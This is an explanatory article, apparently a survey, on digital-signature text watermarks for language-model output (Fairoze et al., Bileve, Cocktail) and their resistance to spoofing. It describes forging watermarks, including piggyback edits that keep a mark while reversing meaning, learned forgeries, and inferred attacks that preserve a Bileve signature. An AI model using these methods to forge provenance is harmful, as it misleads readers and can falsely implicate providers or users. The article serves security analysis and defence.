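# Text watermarks built on digital signatures to resist spoofing: Fairoze et al. and Bileve

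## What is watermark spoofing, and what would a digital signature add?

A text watermark is a hidden mark that the provider of a language model (the organisation that runs it) puts into the text the model generates, so that a detection program can later check where the text came from. Spoofing is forging this mark so that text the model did not write passes as the provider's watermarked output. An attacker may do this to damage the provider's reputation, or to escape responsibility for their own words by blaming a machine. Some watermarks also encode which customer requested the text, and *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) points out that a forger can use these to incriminate that customer.

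Two schemes try to stop spoofing by embedding a digital signature, the standard cryptographic proof of origin, in the words of the text. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues described one in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2025, first version 2023). Zhou, Xu and colleagues added a second signal to the same basic idea in *Bileve* (2024). Both schemes respond to weaknesses in the more common statistical watermark, which slightly biases many word choices in a keyed pattern that a statistical test can detect.

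### How a statistical watermark works

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, from a vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 or more. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. After "The weather today is", the draw might produce "sunny", "cold" or "lovely", any of which would read naturally, and a watermark makes use of this freedom to choose between tokens.

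*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design. Before drawing each token, the program feeds the previous token and a key into a function that produces a random-looking number. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, say of equal size, and then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of drawing a green token by about 7.4, so if the chance would have been 50%, it rises to about 88%. When one continuation is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the bonus changes little, so the text stays sensible but the token carries almost no mark.

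Detection does not require the model. A detector with the key rebuilds the lists position by position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowledge of the lists will hit green about half the time. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, and a green list that takes up a share γ of the vocabulary, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which ordinary text crosses about three times in 100,000.

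In a passage of 200 tokens with lists of equal size, chance alone would give 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A watermarked passage with 140 green tokens has z = 5.7, and the detector flags it. If an attacker replaces a few words, so that "safe" becomes "toxic" and "approved" becomes "banned", the green count might drop to 138 and z to 5.4. The detector would still attribute the passage to the provider, even though it may now mean the opposite of what the model wrote.

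Replacing one token can affect at most two counts, its own and that of the next token, whose lists depend on it. An attacker who knows nothing about the key can therefore replace any five tokens of the passage and keep at least 130 green ones, for a score of at least 4.2, which is still enough to pass detection. Real passages can allow more changes. In tests on OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of 159.5 green tokens in 200, or z = 8.4.

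### Three weaknesses

Zhou and colleagues sort spoofing attacks by the property of the watermark that each one exploits: symmetry, learnability or robustness.

Symmetry means that the same key is used to choose green tokens and to find them. Anyone trusted with the key to run the detector can therefore also watermark their own text, and if the provider publishes the key, anyone at all can do so. Fairoze and colleagues describe the likely result as a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers produce so much falsely marked text that nobody can rely on the detector.

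An attacker without the key may still learn the pattern, because one hidden rule shapes all the provider's output and anyone can collect samples of it. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) forged a watermark this way and concluded that a watermark does not prove which model wrote a text. Newer attacks need less data. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) succeeded 62% of the time against one scheme after training on 100 pairs of texts, while an older attack trained on 10,000 pairs succeeded about 6% of the time. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested forgeries of green-list watermarks, and the detector accepted 98 to 100% of them. Making good-quality forgeries was harder, and the figure fell to between 47 and 64% when the texts also had to pass an automatic quality check.

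Gloaguen and colleagues found that the learned forgeries they examined carried statistical traces that genuine output lacks, and that a provider can use these traces to identify the forgeries given enough text. However, their work predates the attacks of 2025 and 2026 just described, and outsiders cannot run their test because it needs the provider's secret key.

The weakness in the worked example is the watermark's robustness. Designers make watermarks that tolerate changes because a mark that disappeared at the first edit would be useless against a student who rewords an essay. An attacker can exploit this tolerance by taking a genuinely watermarked text and changing a few words, so that the surviving mark makes the altered text appear to come from the model. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) named this piggyback spoofing in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*. In their example, a model writes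 a short biography of Alan Turing, and the edits change his birth year from 1912 to 1950, make him American and replace chemistry with musicology. The z-score is 5.98 both before and after the edits.

Pang and colleagues repeated the exercise at scale on Llama 2 7B (2023), changing one or two words per sentence. About 94% of the altered texts stayed above the detection threshold. The team read 100 of them and found that 92 were fluent and either were wrong or contradicted the original. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a harsher example, in which a tribute to a "problem-solver" becomes an attack on a "troublemaker" while the share of green words falls only from 0.95 to 0.85.

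Better secrecy would not help here, since the attacker never needs the key. The detector counts tokens, and a word that reverses a sentence's meaning can affect the count in the same way as a harmless synonym. Pang and colleagues conclude that piggyback spoofing is unavoidable for robust watermarks, and that a more robust mark gives the attacker more room to change the text. The mark then serves as false evidence against the provider it was meant to protect, which *DualGuard* (2025) treats as a basic reason to defend against spoofing.

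### Who should run the detector?

A provider could deal with symmetry by keeping the key secret and offering detection as a service. Fairoze and colleagues raise two objections. The first is privacy, since a patient who wants to know whether a model wrote a summary of their medical record may not want to send that summary to the company that runs the model. The second is that a provider accused in court of generating harmful text would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether the text bears its watermark. Pang and colleagues also showed that attackers can use the scores a detection service returns to remove watermarks and to forge them.

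These objections are reasons for public detection, which anyone can run with published information and no secret key. A green-list watermark cannot safely support public detection, because anyone who has the information needed to detect the watermark can also add it to their own text.

### Digital signatures

Cryptographers faced the same problem with messages and files: they needed a mark that only one party can make but everyone can check. Their answer was the digital signature, which uses two tools defined in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification.

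A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length string of bits, called a digest. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest, or two different inputs with the same digest. In practice, the digest therefore identifies the exact text, and changing a single letter changes the digest.

The second tool is a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the secret key and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the signer computes its digest and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone can then verify the signature by recomputing the digest from the message they received and using the public key to test whether the signature matches it. The public key can't practically be used to make new signatures. The person checking must know that the public key belongs to the claimed signer, which a certificate from a trusted third party usually establishes.

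What it means for a signature to resist forgery has had a precise definition since the 1980s. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, framed it in terms that cryptographers now state as a game. The attacker receives the public key and may ask the signer to sign any messages at all, choosing each request in the light of the earlier answers. At the end the attacker hands in a message m\* and a signature σ\*, and wins if σ\* verifies for m\* and the signer never signed m\*. The scheme is unforgeable if, for every efficient attacker,

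Pr[attacker wins] ≤ negl(λ),

where λ is the security parameter, which governs the length of the keys, and negl(λ) is a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ.

The game favors the attacker, who wins even if the forged message is nonsense. The attacker can also request signatures on any messages they choose. Goldwasser and colleagues justify this by comparing the signer to a notary, who has to sign more or less whatever documents people bring. A language model's provider is in much the same position, since users choose the prompts. Passing on a genuine signature with the message it was made for does not count as forgery. A signature can establish where a passage came from, but not whether the passage is true or quoted fairly.

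A signature seems to address all three weaknesses. Publishing the verification key does not enable anyone to sign. Collecting samples does not help an attacker, because the game already allows them as many as they can process. If an attacker changes a word of the signed message, the digest changes and verification fails. But as Pang and colleagues note when they suggest signatures as a remedy, even a single innocent edit also destroys the proof of origin.

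### Why the signature has to go into the words

A digital signature usually accompanies a message as separate data. This works for emails and software downloads, whose formats have a place for it. But people tend to copy and paste chatbot text, which leaves the signature behind. Its absence then proves nothing, since most text never had one. Embedding the signature in the text itself is meant to solve this problem. In the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues, the provider signs the opening stretch of text and chooses the tokens that follow so that their hashes encode the signature bit by bit.

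This works only where the model has several plausible next tokens. Suppose that every token hashes to either 0 or 1, and that the next bit of the signature is 1. If a hundred continuations are plausible, about half of them will hash to 1 and the program can draw from those. Fairoze and colleagues take a harder case from earlier work by Kaptchuk and colleagues: "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus". The model will nearly always continue with "Rex". If "Rex" hashes to 0, the program must either write the wrong word or record the wrong bit. A green-list watermark also has little choice of token in a phrase like "Barack Obama", but losing one count out of 200 barely changes its total, whereas a single wrong bit prevents a signature from verifying.

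Min-entropy measures how much choice there is. If the most likely outcome has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, and a draw among eight equally likely tokens has 3. If "Rex" has a probability of 99%, the min-entropy at that point is about 0.014 bits, far too little to carry a chosen bit. Min-entropy is stricter than Shannon entropy, which averages over all outcomes. If one token has half the probability and the rest is spread evenly over 50,000 others, the Shannon entropy is 8.8 bits but the min-entropy is 1, because someone who always guesses the most likely token is right half the time.

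Forced tokens appear in almost any long text, so a signature scheme needs a way to tolerate them. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a string so a decoder can recover the original even if some bits arrive wrong. If any two valid strings of the code differ in at least d places, the decoder can repair up to (d − 1)/2 errors. The simplest code writes every bit three times, and the decoder takes a majority vote. This repairs one wrong copy in each group of three but triples the number of bits the text has to carry.

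## How do Fairoze et al. put a signature into text, and what does it guarantee and cost?

Fairoze et al. embed the signature by selecting among continuations that the model produces. The provider first creates an ordinary signature key pair and a random string r, then publishes r and the public key. Every hash the scheme computes includes r. The watermarking program needs only samples from the model, so the method works with any language model.

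### Writing the signature

The model first writes a short opening stretch in the normal way. The provider signs only the tokens in this stretch, called the message tokens. The theoretical scheme makes the stretch ℓ tokens long, but the team's software counts characters instead, because a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) can cut the same text differently the second time. The team tested stretches of 16 characters, the length of "The council said", and 32 characters.

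Next the program hashes the message t and signs the digest, which gives the signature σ = Sign(H₁(r, t)). It then encodes σ with an error-correcting code and masks the result with a second hash of the same message:

c = H₂(r, t) ⊕ Encode(σ).

The symbol ⊕ means that a bit of the codeword flips wherever the hash has a 1. The mask is necessary because error-correcting codes produce patterns that could show up as a bias in the text. For example, a code that writes every bit three times produces only 000 and 111. The masked bits look random, but anyone who has the message and r can recompute the mask and remove it.

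Next, the program generates the carrier tokens. It draws a block of ℓ characters from the model, hashes it with a third function, H₃, and compares the result with the next bits of c. It keeps the block if they match and otherwise draws another from the same point. Suppose the next two bits are 10 and the model continues "The council said" with "it would repair", which hashes to 01. The program discards that block and draws again until it gets one that hashes to 10, perhaps "that the bridge". Two bits have four possible values, so a block takes four draws on average. Once the program has written all of c this way, the text holds a complete message-signature pair, and the program can begin another.

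This filtering doesn't have to change how the model writes. Suppose four continuations are equally likely, and two hash to 0 and two to 1. If the next bit is effectively random, the program picks from each group half the time, so each continuation still appears a quarter of the time. Filtering is harder when one continuation, like "Rex", is nearly certain. Half the time the next bit rules it out, and the program has to search the few alternatives.

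The error-correcting code handles these cases. After a set number of failed draws, the program keeps the closest block it has found and moves on, leaving a wrong bit for the decoder to correct. In the tests, the program could leave at most two such errors, and the code lengthened the signature from 328 bits to 360. Two corrections get the program past a few predictable phrases but offer little protection against editing, since it may have used both while generating the text. After two errors, the published algorithm keeps redrawing until a block fits, however long that takes.

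### Reading it back

The detector needs the text, the public key and r. It treats the first ℓ characters as a candidate message, hashes each following block to read the bits, removes the mask, repairs any errors and checks the signature against the message. If the check fails, it moves the starting point forward one position and tries again. It returns "true" if it finds a valid signature at any position.

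The detector would flag human writing as watermarked only if the writing happened to contain a valid signature on its own words, which in practice never happens. A green-list detector has to accept a small rate of false alarms. But a text that stops well short of a full message-signature pair carries no usable evidence of the watermark, whereas the evidence from a statistical watermark grows with every token.

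### The four guarantees

Fairoze and colleagues prove a four-part theorem. N is the number of carrier blocks in one pair. The proof puts one bit in each block, so N equals the number of bits in the codeword. Putting two bits in each block halves N.

| Property | What holds, except with negligible probability | Length in the theorem | 328 bits, 16-character blocks, 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The detector accepts any unedited output at least this long | ℓ + ℓN | 2,640 characters |
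| Soundness | Accepted text shares a stretch this long with genuine output | ℓ | 16 characters |
| Robustness | The detector accepts edited text if a stretch this long survives untouched | 2(ℓ + ℓN) | 5,280 characters |
| Distortion-freeness | No efficient test without the public key can tell marked from ordinary output, beyond an advantage that shrinks exponentially with α | none | none |

Here α is the min-entropy of a block, in bits. All four proofs treat the hash functions as random oracles, meaning perfectly random functions that everyone can query. Real hash functions only approximate this, but cryptographers commonly accept proofs that make this assumption.

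The scheme achieves completeness by drawing repeatedly until it gets the right bit. Each draw has about an even chance of success, so a long run of failures is very unlikely, and the error-correcting code covers a few blocks where the model's output is nearly fixed. The robustness proof relies on pairs sitting end to end, so a surviving stretch twice as long as a pair must contain a whole pair. The detector finds it by trying every starting point.

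Soundness rests on the underlying signature scheme being unforgeable. If an attacker could produce accepted text that shared no ℓ-length stretch with genuine output, the detector would have extracted a valid signature on a message the provider never signed. The attacker would then have won the forgery game of Goldwasser and colleagues, which is assumed to be infeasible. This argument needs no assumption about the model's entropy.

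The proof of distortion-freeness assumes that every block has at least α bits of min-entropy, whatever the prompt. It needs this assumption because H₃ must split the likely continuations almost evenly between 0 and 1, which a random function does when no single continuation is too probable. With 20 bits of min-entropy in a block, the split nearly always comes within about 0.2 percentage points of even.

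*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) restates the assumption about α as λ bits per block, where λ is the security parameter, commonly 128. Sixteen characters could hold 128 bits only if each were as unpredictable as a random byte, and readable English is never that unpredictable. The theorem still applies with a smaller α, but it then guarantees much less.

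Fairoze et al. used BLS signatures, which are short and always the same for the same message. If many answers open with the same 16 characters, the next block must therefore encode the same two bits every time, and about three quarters of the possible continuations will almost never appear. A user could cause this deliberately by asking for answers that start with a given phrase. As a partial remedy, Fairoze et al. suggest measuring entropy during generation and extending the message until it has enough. They add that this cannot work for the carrier blocks, because the detector's running time would grow exponentially.

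An earlier scheme, from *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024), avoids this assumption. It uses a secret key to supply the randomness in the model's word choices, and its detector measures how well the text agrees with the key. The watermark is undetectable for any model and any prompt. Entropy matters only for completeness, so the detector may miss text that was too predictable, but the text itself is no worse. In the signature scheme, predictability can distort the output or stall the program.

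The secret-key scheme does not protect against spoofing. Its soundness guarantee covers only text written independently of the key. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, point out that this leaves out text from any attacker who has seen watermarked output. Christ and colleagues note that a provider could publish the key to let everyone run the detector, but that would end the watermark's undetectability and bring back the symmetry problem. Cohen and colleagues credit the signature scheme as the first publicly detectable one.

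### How much text a signature takes

At two bits per block, a 328-bit signature needs 164 blocks. Each block has 16 characters, so the signature takes 2,624 characters, or 2,640 with the message. The program generates about four times as much text as it keeps. The robustness theorem applies only if 5,280 consecutive characters, or nearly 900 words, are unchanged. An output with only one message-signature pair is too short for the theorem to cover edits.

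The paper reports about 1,000 tokens per signature for 16-character blocks and about 2,000 for 32-character blocks. These figures do not quite match the arithmetic, since 2,640 characters would be about 660 tokens at a typical four characters per token. The paper also gives roughly 1,000 tokens whether a 16-character block carries one bit or two, although one bit per block should take twice as much text. By either count, a signature needs several times the 200 tokens in which a green-list watermark shows up clearly, and many chatbot answers are too short to hold one.

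Packing more bits into each block shortens the text but takes more draws. The expected amount of text drawn is

2^β · (λ/β) · ℓ

characters, where β is the number of bits per block and λ here is the length of the encoded signature. Going from one bit to two costs nothing, since there are half as many blocks and each takes twice as many draws. At four bits the carrier text shrinks to 1,312 characters, but each block takes 16 draws on average and the total work doubles. Fairoze and colleagues think their quality results leave room for more compact settings, and note that a provider could run the draws in parallel.

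### What a forger may still change

The soundness definition requires a forgery to share only one stretch of length ℓ with genuine watermarked text, which is weaker than Fairoze et al.'s claim that any forgery must contain "an overwhelming portion of tokens from genuine watermarked text". At the tested setting, ℓ is 16 characters, the length of "At the same time". The proof establishes a stricter condition, that the shared stretch must be one the provider signed as a message. That stretch is still only one of the 165 blocks in a message-signature pair, or 0.6%. The other 164 blocks hold the signature, which does not cover them.

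Fairoze et al. warn that in the simplest version of their scheme, someone can change the text without invalidating the signature. H₃ hashes each carrier block separately, so anyone who knows where a pair is can replace a block with different wording that hashes to the same bits, without affecting the others.

Fairoze et al. address this by chaining the hashes, so that the input to H₃ for each block includes all the carrier blocks before it and nobody can swap one block in isolation. This defeats the casual form of piggyback spoofing. If an attacker changes "safe" to "toxic" near the start of a pair, roughly half the later bits are wrong and the signature fails to verify.

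Fairoze et al. claim only that chaining makes the attack "more difficult", and their definition justifies this caution. The chain contains no secret, because a public detector must be able to compute it, and the signing key still signs only the message. The soundness theorem has the same 16-character requirement with chaining as without it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a text with a genuine message and carrier blocks that someone else composed. Fairoze et al. say the construction can be adapted to require a longer overlap. Signing a longer opening would do this, but the blocks carrying that signature would remain unsigned.

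Words outside the pair have no protection either. The detector returns "true" for the whole text as soon as it finds one valid pair, so an attacker can put a genuine passage inside a hostile article. Repeating the signature for robustness allows a similar attack. If an output has four pairs, someone can rewrite the first half and leave the second alone, and the detector will still accept the result. If the detector also reported where it found the pair, readers could see which words can be traced to the provider.

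Chaining also has a drawback for honest users. Replacing one word with another of the same length scrambles everything that follows in the pair, whereas without chaining it would damage only the bits of the one or two blocks it touches, which the code might repair. Adding or deleting a character breaks the pair with or without chaining, because it shifts all the later block boundaries.

The published pseudocode also seems to contain a mistake. After planting an error, the generator adds the intended bits to the chain, while the detector adds the bits it actually reads. The two chains would then diverge, so a single planted error would corrupt the rest of the signature. A simpler version in the paper's appendix chains only the text and does not have this problem.

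### What the experiments found

The experiments date from 2023 to 2025 and used models that were small even then. To test text quality, Fairoze et al. had Mistral 7B continue news-like web pages with and without a watermark, with 250 completions per setting, and used GPT-4 Turbo to score the results from 0 to 100. All the average scores fell between 27 and 40, including those for unmarked text, and scores varied widely within every setting. Fairoze et al. see this as evidence that the watermark does not distort the output.

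This evidence is fairly weak. The scores are so low and scattered that a moderate loss of quality could go unnoticed, and scoring answers one at a time would not reveal the repeated-opening problem. Fairoze et al. also prevented the model from stopping before the signature was complete, and made the unmarked completions equally long. The comparison therefore leaves out what may be the most obvious drawback for a user, which is that the model keeps writing after it has answered the question.

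Generation was slower than without a watermark, but about twice as fast as with the scheme of Christ and colleagues, which must first convert the model's vocabulary to single bits. Neither program was optimized. In tests with ten prompts on OPT-2.7B, a model from 2022, some runs without the error-correcting code spent a long time looking for a block that fit. Using the code to allow two planted errors removed most of these delays.

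Detection took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the secret-key scheme, but the team ran the detector with the signature's starting point already known. On a text from an unknown source, the detector would have to try every starting point, so the time would grow in proportion to the length of the text.

### The limits the authors name

Fairoze and colleagues write that the main barriers to general use are that a signature takes up many tokens and that anyone free to edit the text can easily destroy it. Lin and colleagues later likewise describe the watermark as undetectable and unforgeable but not robust. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, call this type of scheme weakly robust, because an unbroken span of the text has to survive. Fairoze and colleagues sketch a version that would apply error correction to the message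 and signature together so that both could withstand some edits, but they did not build it. They consider the existing scheme ready for long texts when robustness is not a concern.

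## How does Bileve add a second signal, and does it stop spoofing?

A single edit can destroy a signature-only watermark, so Zhou and colleagues designed Bileve to keep some evidence of origin after editing. It embeds signature bits and a statistical signal in the same tokens. Editing the text breaks the signature, but the statistical signal should survive light edits. If only the statistical signal remains, the detector reports that the model wrote the text and someone then changed it.

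### Writing both marks

Bileve packs its signature more tightly than the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues. In the tests, the model writes 44 message tokens, the provider signs their hash, and each of the next 256 tokens carries one bit of the signature, so a complete text takes 300 tokens. Every carrier token must match its bit because Zhou and colleagues leave out error correction, which they think would help forgers. They also test this signature without the second signal, as a baseline called the single-level signature (SLS). SLS constrains the text more than the Fairoze scheme it imitates, which can tolerate two errors.

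The second mark uses a key sequence, an idea from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Bileve's sequence has 300 entries, and each entry gives every token in the vocabulary a random number between 0 and 1. At each position the program ranks the whole vocabulary twice, once by the model's probabilities and once by the random numbers, counting up from 0 for the lowest. It then combines the two ranks:

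score = R(p) + γ · R(ξ).

Here p is the token's probability, ξ is its random number, R is the rank, and γ is a weight, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.001. For a message token, the program takes the token with the highest score. For a carrier token, it takes the highest-scoring token whose hash equals the next signature bit. The chosen tokens tend to have high random numbers, and the detector looks for this pattern.

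This procedure is deterministic, so a prompt would always produce the same opening. To vary the output, the program starts each text at a random entry in the sequence and returns to the first entry after the last. A prompt can therefore have up to 300 different openings.

### Five verdicts

Anyone who runs the detector receives the public key, the hash function that reads the bits, and the key sequence. To test for the statistical signal, the detector looks up the random number ξₜ of each token in the text and computes the alignment cost

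d = (1/T) · Σ log(1 − ξₜ),

where T is the number of tokens. A token whose random number is 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the sum, and one with 0.95 contributes −3.0. Unrelated text averages about −1, and marked text scores lower. The detector tries every starting point in the key sequence and keeps the lowest cost. It then repeats the test with 100 freshly made random sequences and computes

p = (1 + number of random sequences that fit at least as well) / 101.

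A p-value below 0.01 counts as evidence that the model wrote the text. When the detector tests a whole text whose signature has failed, it can also skip a token or a key-sequence entry at a fixed penalty, so an inserted or deleted word does not misalign everything after it.

The detector checks the signature first, and the result determines which alignment test it may need:

| Signature | Next step | Result | Verdict |
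|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | None, if the provider raises no doubt | – | The model wrote the text |
| Valid | Provider objects, so test the text in segments | One segment fits badly | Someone replaced tokens without breaking the signature |
| Valid | Provider objects, so test the text in segments | All segments fit | The model probably wrote it, and its safety measures need work |
| Invalid | Test the whole text | Small p-value | The model wrote it, but someone altered it |
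| Invalid | Test the whole text | Large p-value | The text came from elsewhere |

The paper's text and diagram order the carrier candidates by the combined score, but its printed algorithm computes that score and then sorts by the model's logits. The difference matters for these tests because sorting by logits would leave the statistical signal in only the 44 message tokens. The reported measurements suggest that the experiments used the score. An untouched segment from the middle of a text had a cost of −2.5, which would have been much closer to −1 if the carrier tokens had been chosen without regard to the random numbers.

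### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested Bileve in 2024 on OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, models from 2022 and 2023. The models completed passages from the OpenGen dataset and answered questions from the LFQA dataset. The team compared Bileve with SLS and with Unigram, a green-list watermark that uses the same list at every position.

With OPT-1.3B, SLS, Bileve and Unigram all detected every unedited text. Randomly deleting, adding or replacing 10% of the tokens cut the detection rate of SLS from 1.000 to 0.000. Bileve still detected 0.998 of the texts on OpenGen and 0.999 on LFQA, while Unigram detected 0.992 and 0.997. Bileve therefore recovers the robustness of a statistical watermark by using one. After the edits, its signature is as useless as that of SLS, and all the remaining evidence comes from the key sequence.

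That evidence also reintroduces false alarms, which a signature practically never produces. The smallest possible p-value is 1/101, just under 0.01, so a text passes only if it fits the true key sequence better than all 100 random ones. Unrelated text will do this by chance about once in 101 tries. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 0.000, which is lower than the test should give over a large sample.

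The evidence on spoofing consists of single worked examples. Zhou and colleagues test a version of piggyback spoofing that they call "semantic manipulation". The attacker asks a language model to make a text as offensive as possible within a limit on edits, and lowers the limit until the detector accepts the result. In the Unigram example, a comparison of people with cats becomes a comparison of men with women, and the z-score drops only from 10.9 to 10.5. In the Bileve example, changing "mature" to "awful" makes the signature fail. The p-value is 0.01, so the detector reports that the text was altered.

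This improves on a green-list detector, which would have attributed the insult to the provider without qualification. But one example doesn't establish a success rate, and the attacker in it didn't try to preserve the signature. The paper has no theorems, and its claim of unforgeability relies on the underlying signature, which covers only the 44 message tokens.

### The cost in quality

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Bileve's perplexity was 23.08% lower than that of SLS on OpenGen with OPT-1.3B, though higher than Unigram's. It improves on SLS because it works down a ranked list of candidate tokens, while SLS draws candidates at random according to their probabilities and so sometimes picks an unlikely one.

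The drawback of ranks is that they discard the size of the gap between two probabilities. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the random part of the score ranges from 0 to about 50. A token with a high random score can therefore overtake one that the model ranks nearly 50 places higher, whatever their probabilities. After "Barack", the model may give "Obama" a 99% chance, but "Obama" still ranks only one place above the runner-up. The runner-up will outscore "Obama" if it is more than 1,000 places higher in the random ranking.

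If the program follows the formula as printed, the model's first choice would be picked only about 18% of the time among message tokens, and about 13% among carrier tokens, where it also needs the right hash. The sample answers in the paper read better than these odds suggest, so the program may limit the effect in a way the formula doesn't show. The same weight would do more damage in newer models with larger vocabularies. With 128,000 tokens, it could lift a token by 128 places.

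Even a perfect ranking would leave the problem of forced words, since without error correction "Obama" has to give way half the time.

Zhou and colleagues argue that perplexity exaggerates the damage, because repetitive text scores well on it. They had GPT-4 Turbo score answers using Fairoze and colleagues' method, and Bileve and Unigram both averaged 16, with spreads of 6.52 and 9.62 respectively. Again, we can learn little about the watermark from scores this low. When asked what a mayor does, the model with Unigram produced "Uhhhh" at length, while with Bileve it blamed the city council for bad planning. The team also reports that human evaluation found no noticeable loss of quality, but supports this only with sample texts, not figures.

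Suggested remedies include spreading each bit over a block of tokens and skipping the signature where the model has little choice of token. Skipping would complicate public detection, because the skipped tokens are hard to identify without the model.

### What a forger could still do

Like the simplest version of the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues, Bileve hashes each carrier token separately and does not cover these tokens with its signature. A substituted token carries the same bit as the original half the time, which leaves the signature valid. Zhou and colleagues call this the signature preservation attack. They consider it rare, since the replacement must also fit the sentence.

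An attacker doesn't have to rely on luck, though, because the hash function is public. If ten one-token insults would fit a sentence, the chance that none of them has the right bit is less than one in a thousand.

Bileve defends against spoofing by testing the text in segments, but the detector does this only if the provider objects. The paper gives offensive content as an example of a reason to object. A changed date or dose might go unnoticed, and the detector would then attribute the altered text to the model.

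The segment test may also miss small changes. Zhou and colleagues divided one text into five segments and attacked the third, whose cost rose from −2.5 to −1.3. They do not say how many tokens they replaced, but −1.3 is close to the cost of unrelated text, which suggests they replaced most of the segment. Replacing one token out of 60 would shift the average by only about 0.025, much less than the ordinary variation between segments. The p-value would probably not change either, since a segment can lose a few matching tokens and still score better than all 100 random sequences.

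The published algorithm seems to allow a more serious attack, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. Only the signing step uses the secret key, so an attacker could keep the 44 message tokens of a genuine text and read off its signature bits. The attacker could then run the remaining steps with another model and a malicious prompt, using the public hash function and key sequence. The new text would have a valid signature and a normal alignment throughout. If the provider objected, the segment test would find nothing wrong, and the text would be attributed to a failure of the provider's own safety measures.

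The verdict "the model wrote it, but someone altered it" is even easier to obtain, because it requires no valid signature. Anyone with the key sequence could pass the whole-text test by choosing tokens with high random numbers. This too is an inference from the design, but Zhou and colleagues find the same symmetry weakness in earlier watermarks. Milis and colleagues found that forging other statistical watermarks becomes feasible once their detectors are fully public. Keeping the key sequence secret would prevent this imitation, but outsiders could then check only the fragile signature.

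### Signatures that fail on unedited text

In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make three criticisms of Bileve. They argue from its design that the signature leaves the carrier tokens unprotected. The other two criticisms are based on measurements they made by running Bileve's official software on Llama-3.2-1B with prompts from web news.

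The software's default settings differ from those in the paper. It uses 512 carrier tokens instead of 256, so a complete text takes 556 tokens. Its default of 20 random sequences also keeps the p-value at or above 1/21, or about 0.048, so it can never fall to the paper's threshold of 0.01.

The most damaging result is that the signature failed on 91.1% of 500 unedited texts. When Feng and colleagues gave the detector the stored token numbers instead of the text, every signature passed, so the failures came from re-tokenizing the text. For example, a model may generate "nobody" as two tokens, "no" and "body", while the tokenizer converts it back into one. Because each token carries one bit, every later bit then shifts by one place. Fairoze and colleagues avoid this problem by counting characters.

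Other work confirms that such mismatches are common. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, found at least one mismatch in 33.6% of 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B and in 53.0% of 400-token texts. The figure for Bileve is even higher, possibly because it selects tokens by rank. In Yan and Murawaki's data, the tokens that cause mismatches made up 1.5% of the 64 most likely candidates but had only 0.18% of the probability, so selecting by rank would choose them more often than ordinary sampling does.

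After this failure, the detector finds an invalid signature, runs the whole-text test and, if the statistical signal is strong enough, wrongly reports that an honest user's unedited text was altered. Zhou and colleagues would not have seen the problem if they checked stored tokens. Their perfect score for SLS on unedited text suggests that they did, since SLS has no second signal to use when the signature check fails.

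This flaw looks repairable. *Look It Up* (2026) describes another watermark with one bit per token, whose program redraws any token that would not survive re-tokenization. Redraws are rare enough to have a negligible effect on quality.

Feng and colleagues also criticized the quality of Bileve's text. They measured a perplexity of 62.2 for Bileve and 10.3 for their own scheme, Cocktail. Their statement that Bileve raises perplexity "about sixfold" compares it with Cocktail, not with unmarked text. Detecting Bileve's watermark took 144 seconds per text, even after they optimized the code.

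### Cocktail: two statistical signals

Cocktail keeps Bileve's pairing of a robust mark with a fragile one but does not use a signature. Both marks are statistical and use green and red lists, but they have different secret keys and derive each list from different amounts of the preceding text. The robust mark uses only the previous token, so an edit changes few lists. The fragile mark uses all the text so far, so an edit near the beginning changes nearly every list after it.

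In Cocktail, each token carries both signals. Before drawing a token, the program adjusts the model's probabilities in 30 rounds, assigning each round to one of the signals. If the green tokens in a round have total probability q, the program multiplies each green token's probability by 2 − q and each red token's by 1 − q. With q = 0.6, the factors are 1.4 and 0.4, and the probabilities still add up to 1. Averaged over all possible green and red lists, each token keeps its original probability, so Cocktail avoids Bileve's loss of quality.

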